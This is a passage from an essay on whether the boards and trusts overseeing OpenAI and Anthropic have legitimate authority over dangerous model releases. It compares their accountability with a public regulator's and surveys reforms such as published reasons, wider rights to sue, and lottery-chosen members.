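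Acceptance can also be undeserved. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of when it is deserved. They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no world electorate chose, and thought these could be legitimate without global democracy. They asked whether democratic states continue to consent to an institution, whether it avoids serious injustice, whether it does more good than any feasible alternative, and whether it keeps to its own goals and procedures. They also wanted it to release enough information for outsiders to check its work and dispute the terms on which it is held accountable.

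Most of Buchanan and Keohane's questions apply to company boards, although they did not have such boards in mind. Boards are probably better than nothing, but that advantage shrinks once a government can create something better. Their record of keeping to stated goals is mixed, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and no trustee is known to have objected. They do worst at providing information. Before Anthropic's listing, loops noted that the Trust did not have to make any public filings about itself.

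The lack of information also makes it harder to justify deferring to a board because of its good results. Such results can be a reason to defer, but only if outsiders can check how the board reached its decisions. If a board approves ten models and no disaster follows, it may have been careful or lucky, or the models may have been harmless anyway. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what the directors had seen and why they approved the models.

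### Until there is a law

While the law is missing, it seems fairest to think of a board as being like a passer-by who directs traffic around a crash. He has no official authority, but drivers are still right to follow his signals. He should hand over when the police arrive, and he certainly should not keep them away. Some restraint is better than none, so OpenAI's safety committee should stop a dangerous model even though nobody elected it.

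The companies' leaders no longer present their boards as a reason to do without a regulator. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a call to regulate the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). One of the five goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that all AI developers follow safe practices "enforced by regulation". The companies still lobby over what the rules should be, but they accept, at least on paper, that the state should enforce them.

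Some supporters of boards worry instead that the state will have too much power. Newsday reports that Daniel Zingale, who led the commission that advised OpenAI on its nonprofit, warned against leaving AI to companies alone or to government alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this concern. The concern is a reason to keep boards as well as a regulator, which the argument allows.

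A regulator's authority from the public is also incomplete. An American agency answers to Americans, but a dangerous American model could also kill people in Brazil or Kenya, who have no vote in the United States. If everyone at risk had to authorise the decision, no regulator in the world would qualify. But a regulator has authority from many of the people at risk, and governments can extend it by treaty, while a self-selecting board has authority from none of them. That difference is enough to reject the claim that a board can replace a regulator. Since public authority comes in degrees, a board could still acquire more of it than it has now.

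### Who appoints them, removes them and sues them

The table compares the people who might decide about a dangerous model. The agency head is the chief of a hypothetical American AI regulator.

| | Who appoints them? | Who can remove them? | Who can demand reasons? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | The same board, or a court in a serious case | Attorneys general | Attorneys general; sometimes fellow directors |
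| Trustee of Anthropic's Trust | The other trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The other trustees, when a one-year term ends | Mainly those who can sue | Anthropic; groups of large, long-standing stockholders |
| Director of a public benefit corporation (PBC) | At OpenAI, the Foundation; at Anthropic, the Trust and the founders | Mostly the same bodies | Stockholders | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
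| Agency head | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president; Congress by impeachment | Congress and the courts | Companies, and members of the public whom a decision injures |

A trustee answers mainly to the company that the Trust is supposed to restrain. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, write that trustees must consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The company and its stockholders can also go to court if the trustees neglect their purpose. Stockholders and the company have good reason to sue trustees who damage the business without cause, but much less reason to sue trustees who are too lenient, because the company and its stockholders usually make money from leniency.

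PBC directors have more freedom from stockholders than ordinary directors do. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price, though this freedom does not make them answerable to the public.

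Delaware also limits which stockholders can complain. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), plaintiffs who want to enforce the duty to balance interests must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. At the closing price on Anthropic's second day of trading, this came to

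$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$88.91} \approx 22{,}495\text{ shares}$$

Four hundred people with $5,000 of stock each could therefore sue together. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the 2 per cent rule applies in full. When its restructuring closed, the Foundation's 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion, and the minimum holding was worth about

$$0.02 \times \frac{\$130\text{ billion}}{0.26} = \$10\text{ billion}$$

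Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, put his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025, only half of what he would have needed to sue the company's directors. A stock market listing puts more commercial pressure on an AI company, but it also lets far more people sue its directors.

Stockholders who sued the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) would rarely win. In the July 2026 case that first applied the PBC rules, stockholders complained that directors had not properly checked the market for a better deal. Simmerman and colleagues explain that this complaint concerned only the stockholders' own financial interests, and did not challenge how the directors had balanced those interests against the others they must consider. A plaintiff who thought a release reckless could make that broader challenge, but would still have to overcome the lenient test that protects PBC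 directors. A plaintiff suing on the company's behalf would normally also need to have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so a campaign group could not buy stock after a reckless launch and then sue over it.

### Why the people at risk usually cannot sue

A resident of a city that a model might endanger has none of these rights. PBC directors owe the public no duty, purpose trusts have no beneficiaries, and charity law leaves enforcement mainly to attorneys general. In federal court, a plaintiff must also show a concrete injury, and a danger shared with everyone else is seldom enough.

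After an accident, a victim can sue for her own losses, but she must trace the harm to a particular model and usually prove that the company was careless. The company may also be unable to pay. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, which is a lot compared with the damages in an ordinary lawsuit but not compared with the losses from a pandemic.

The public has somewhat better access to the courts when an agency makes the decision. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers, who would have to pay for the injuries, sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not given adequate reasons, and the government issued a new rule the following year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nobody outside the company could have asked a judge to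 make it justify the change in the same way.

Agencies are less answerable than this one case suggests. Courts are much more reluctant to order an agency to enforce a rule than to review its decision to repeal one, and individuals seldom have an insurer's money or direct financial interest.

### What reform could change

Several reforms would make boards more accountable or more representative. A company could adopt some of them tomorrow, but others need a legislature.

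| Proposal | Defect it addresses | What a company can do alone | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected safety staff with a separate budget | The board learns of dangers from people whom the chief executive can dismiss | Change contracts and reporting lines | The same protection at every developer |
| Published reasons | Outsiders cannot judge decisions | Publish them | A general duty to publish, with penalties |
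| Wider rights to sue | The people at risk cannot enforce the mission | Let outsiders enforce a purpose trust | A public right to sue PBC directors |
| Public officials or a lottery choose some members | The board chooses itself | Offer seats | Seats that a company cannot refuse or abolish |
| A safety committee on every AI company's board | Some developers may have nobody with this duty | Create its own committee | A requirement for all |

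Caputo focuses on the people below the board. In 2024 OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and membership rotated every year. If a lower team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive using information from people he had chosen. Caputo would have the board ratify these appointments and protect the safety staff from removal. A fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

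Caputo modeled these protections against dismissal on those of independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose commissioners have since lost theirs in *Slaughter*. Companies can still grant them by contract. A safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore be harder to dismiss for an unwelcome finding than the head of a federal agency, which is an advantage of private oversight. But protected staff can obstruct good decisions as well as bad ones, and Caputo thought outside regulation would still be necessary.

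Outsiders could judge the board more easily if it published its reasons, as Meta's Oversight Board has shown with its rulings. The law currently requires little disclosure. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but under the Delaware Code, the company's charter or bylaws determine whether the public may see the report. Anthropic publishes its *Public Benefit Report* anyway. But a review of broad goals is less useful than an explanation of why directors approved a particular model despite a particular test result.

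Trustees who publish honest reasons for their decisions could still be wrong, because they would have to rely on Anthropic's monitoring of itself. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules for itself and explaining how it applies them, but weaker at monitoring its own failures. He notes that at companies from Enron to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models, and that it may lose track of its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code.

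Tallarita argued that outsiders need both the power and the incentive to enforce a board's mission, following James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He argued that no contract can specify in advance whom a board should hire or how it should weigh safety against revenue, and that outsiders cannot see directors' character. Wider rights to sue would give outsiders that power and incentive.

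Anthropic could do part of this without a new statute. With the consents that an amendment requires, it could add a university, a consumer group or an association of AI safety researchers to the list of those who may enforce the Trust. Giving these groups an incentive to sue would be harder, since they would gain no money from winning. Anthropic could set aside a fund for legal costs, or a legislature could pay for public litigation. Either would have to guard against competitors who sue to cause trouble, though Musk's case against OpenAI shows that a rival may be the only one with enough money and motivation to sue. Judges would be better at deciding whether trustees had ignored a warning than whether a model was safe.

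Changing who sits on the board would address the lack of public authority most directly. McDonnell and Rozenshtein compare their idea of having the government appoint a few directors to proposals for a "golden share" in the largest banks, which would give banking regulators special rights. A milder version would seat government observers on the board. Employees or AI safety organisations could choose other directors. An outsider at board meetings would make it harder to keep a bad test result from the government, but one vote on a board of seven or eleven would rarely stop a release.

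Government seats on a company's board have a discouraging precedent in Fannie Mae, a huge mortgage company with private shareholders. For decades, the president could appoint five of its 18 directors, but it still misstated its profits for years and needed a government rescue in 2008. An AI company might also reasonably worry that an administration would use a board seat to press for military contracts.

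If members were chosen by lottery, neither the company nor the president would pick them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends democratic oversight of decisions about AI development, and random selection is one way to provide it. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from experts over several weekends and recommended changing the constitution. Voters then approved the change by about two to one. The citizens had only an advisory role, and the authority for the change came from the referendum.

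Randomly chosen trustees would struggle to interpret a technical safety report in the two weeks before a launch, and would depend on whoever explained it to them. They could do better on questions that don't require technical skill, such as how much delay the public would accept to reduce a given risk. Anthropic's trustees could ask a citizens' panel for advice on such questions now, and give their reasons whenever they didn't follow it.

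In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the report, Lévesque (2026) names shareholder activism and the stricter duties of securities law as two ways to hold a company to its stated mission once it lists its shares. At Anthropic, activists cannot win a general vote against the founders, who hold 50.1 per cent. Activists can still ask awkward questions in public, and Gadinis expects companies to answer many of them because they want investors' trust.

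Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. If Anthropic falsely told the market that it had held back a model until the safeguards were ready, stockholders who lost money could sue. But disclosing a weakness in advance helps protect a company from such suits. The prospectus's warning about incomplete monitoring informs the public, but also makes it harder for an investor to claim later that Anthropic hid the problem. A company that tells investors the truth about a dangerous model can still release it and comply fully with securities law.

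Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. The requirement would cover companies whose founders never wanted a committee, which no voluntary reform can do. It would also protect the committee from managers who found it inconvenient. When a company voluntarily grants protected jobs, outside enforcers or citizens' panels, it can usually find a way to take them back. A committee required by statute, with some members appointed by public officials and duties enforced by a court, would have a respectable claim to public authority. That claim would come from the state, and somebody in government would still have to check that the committees did their work.
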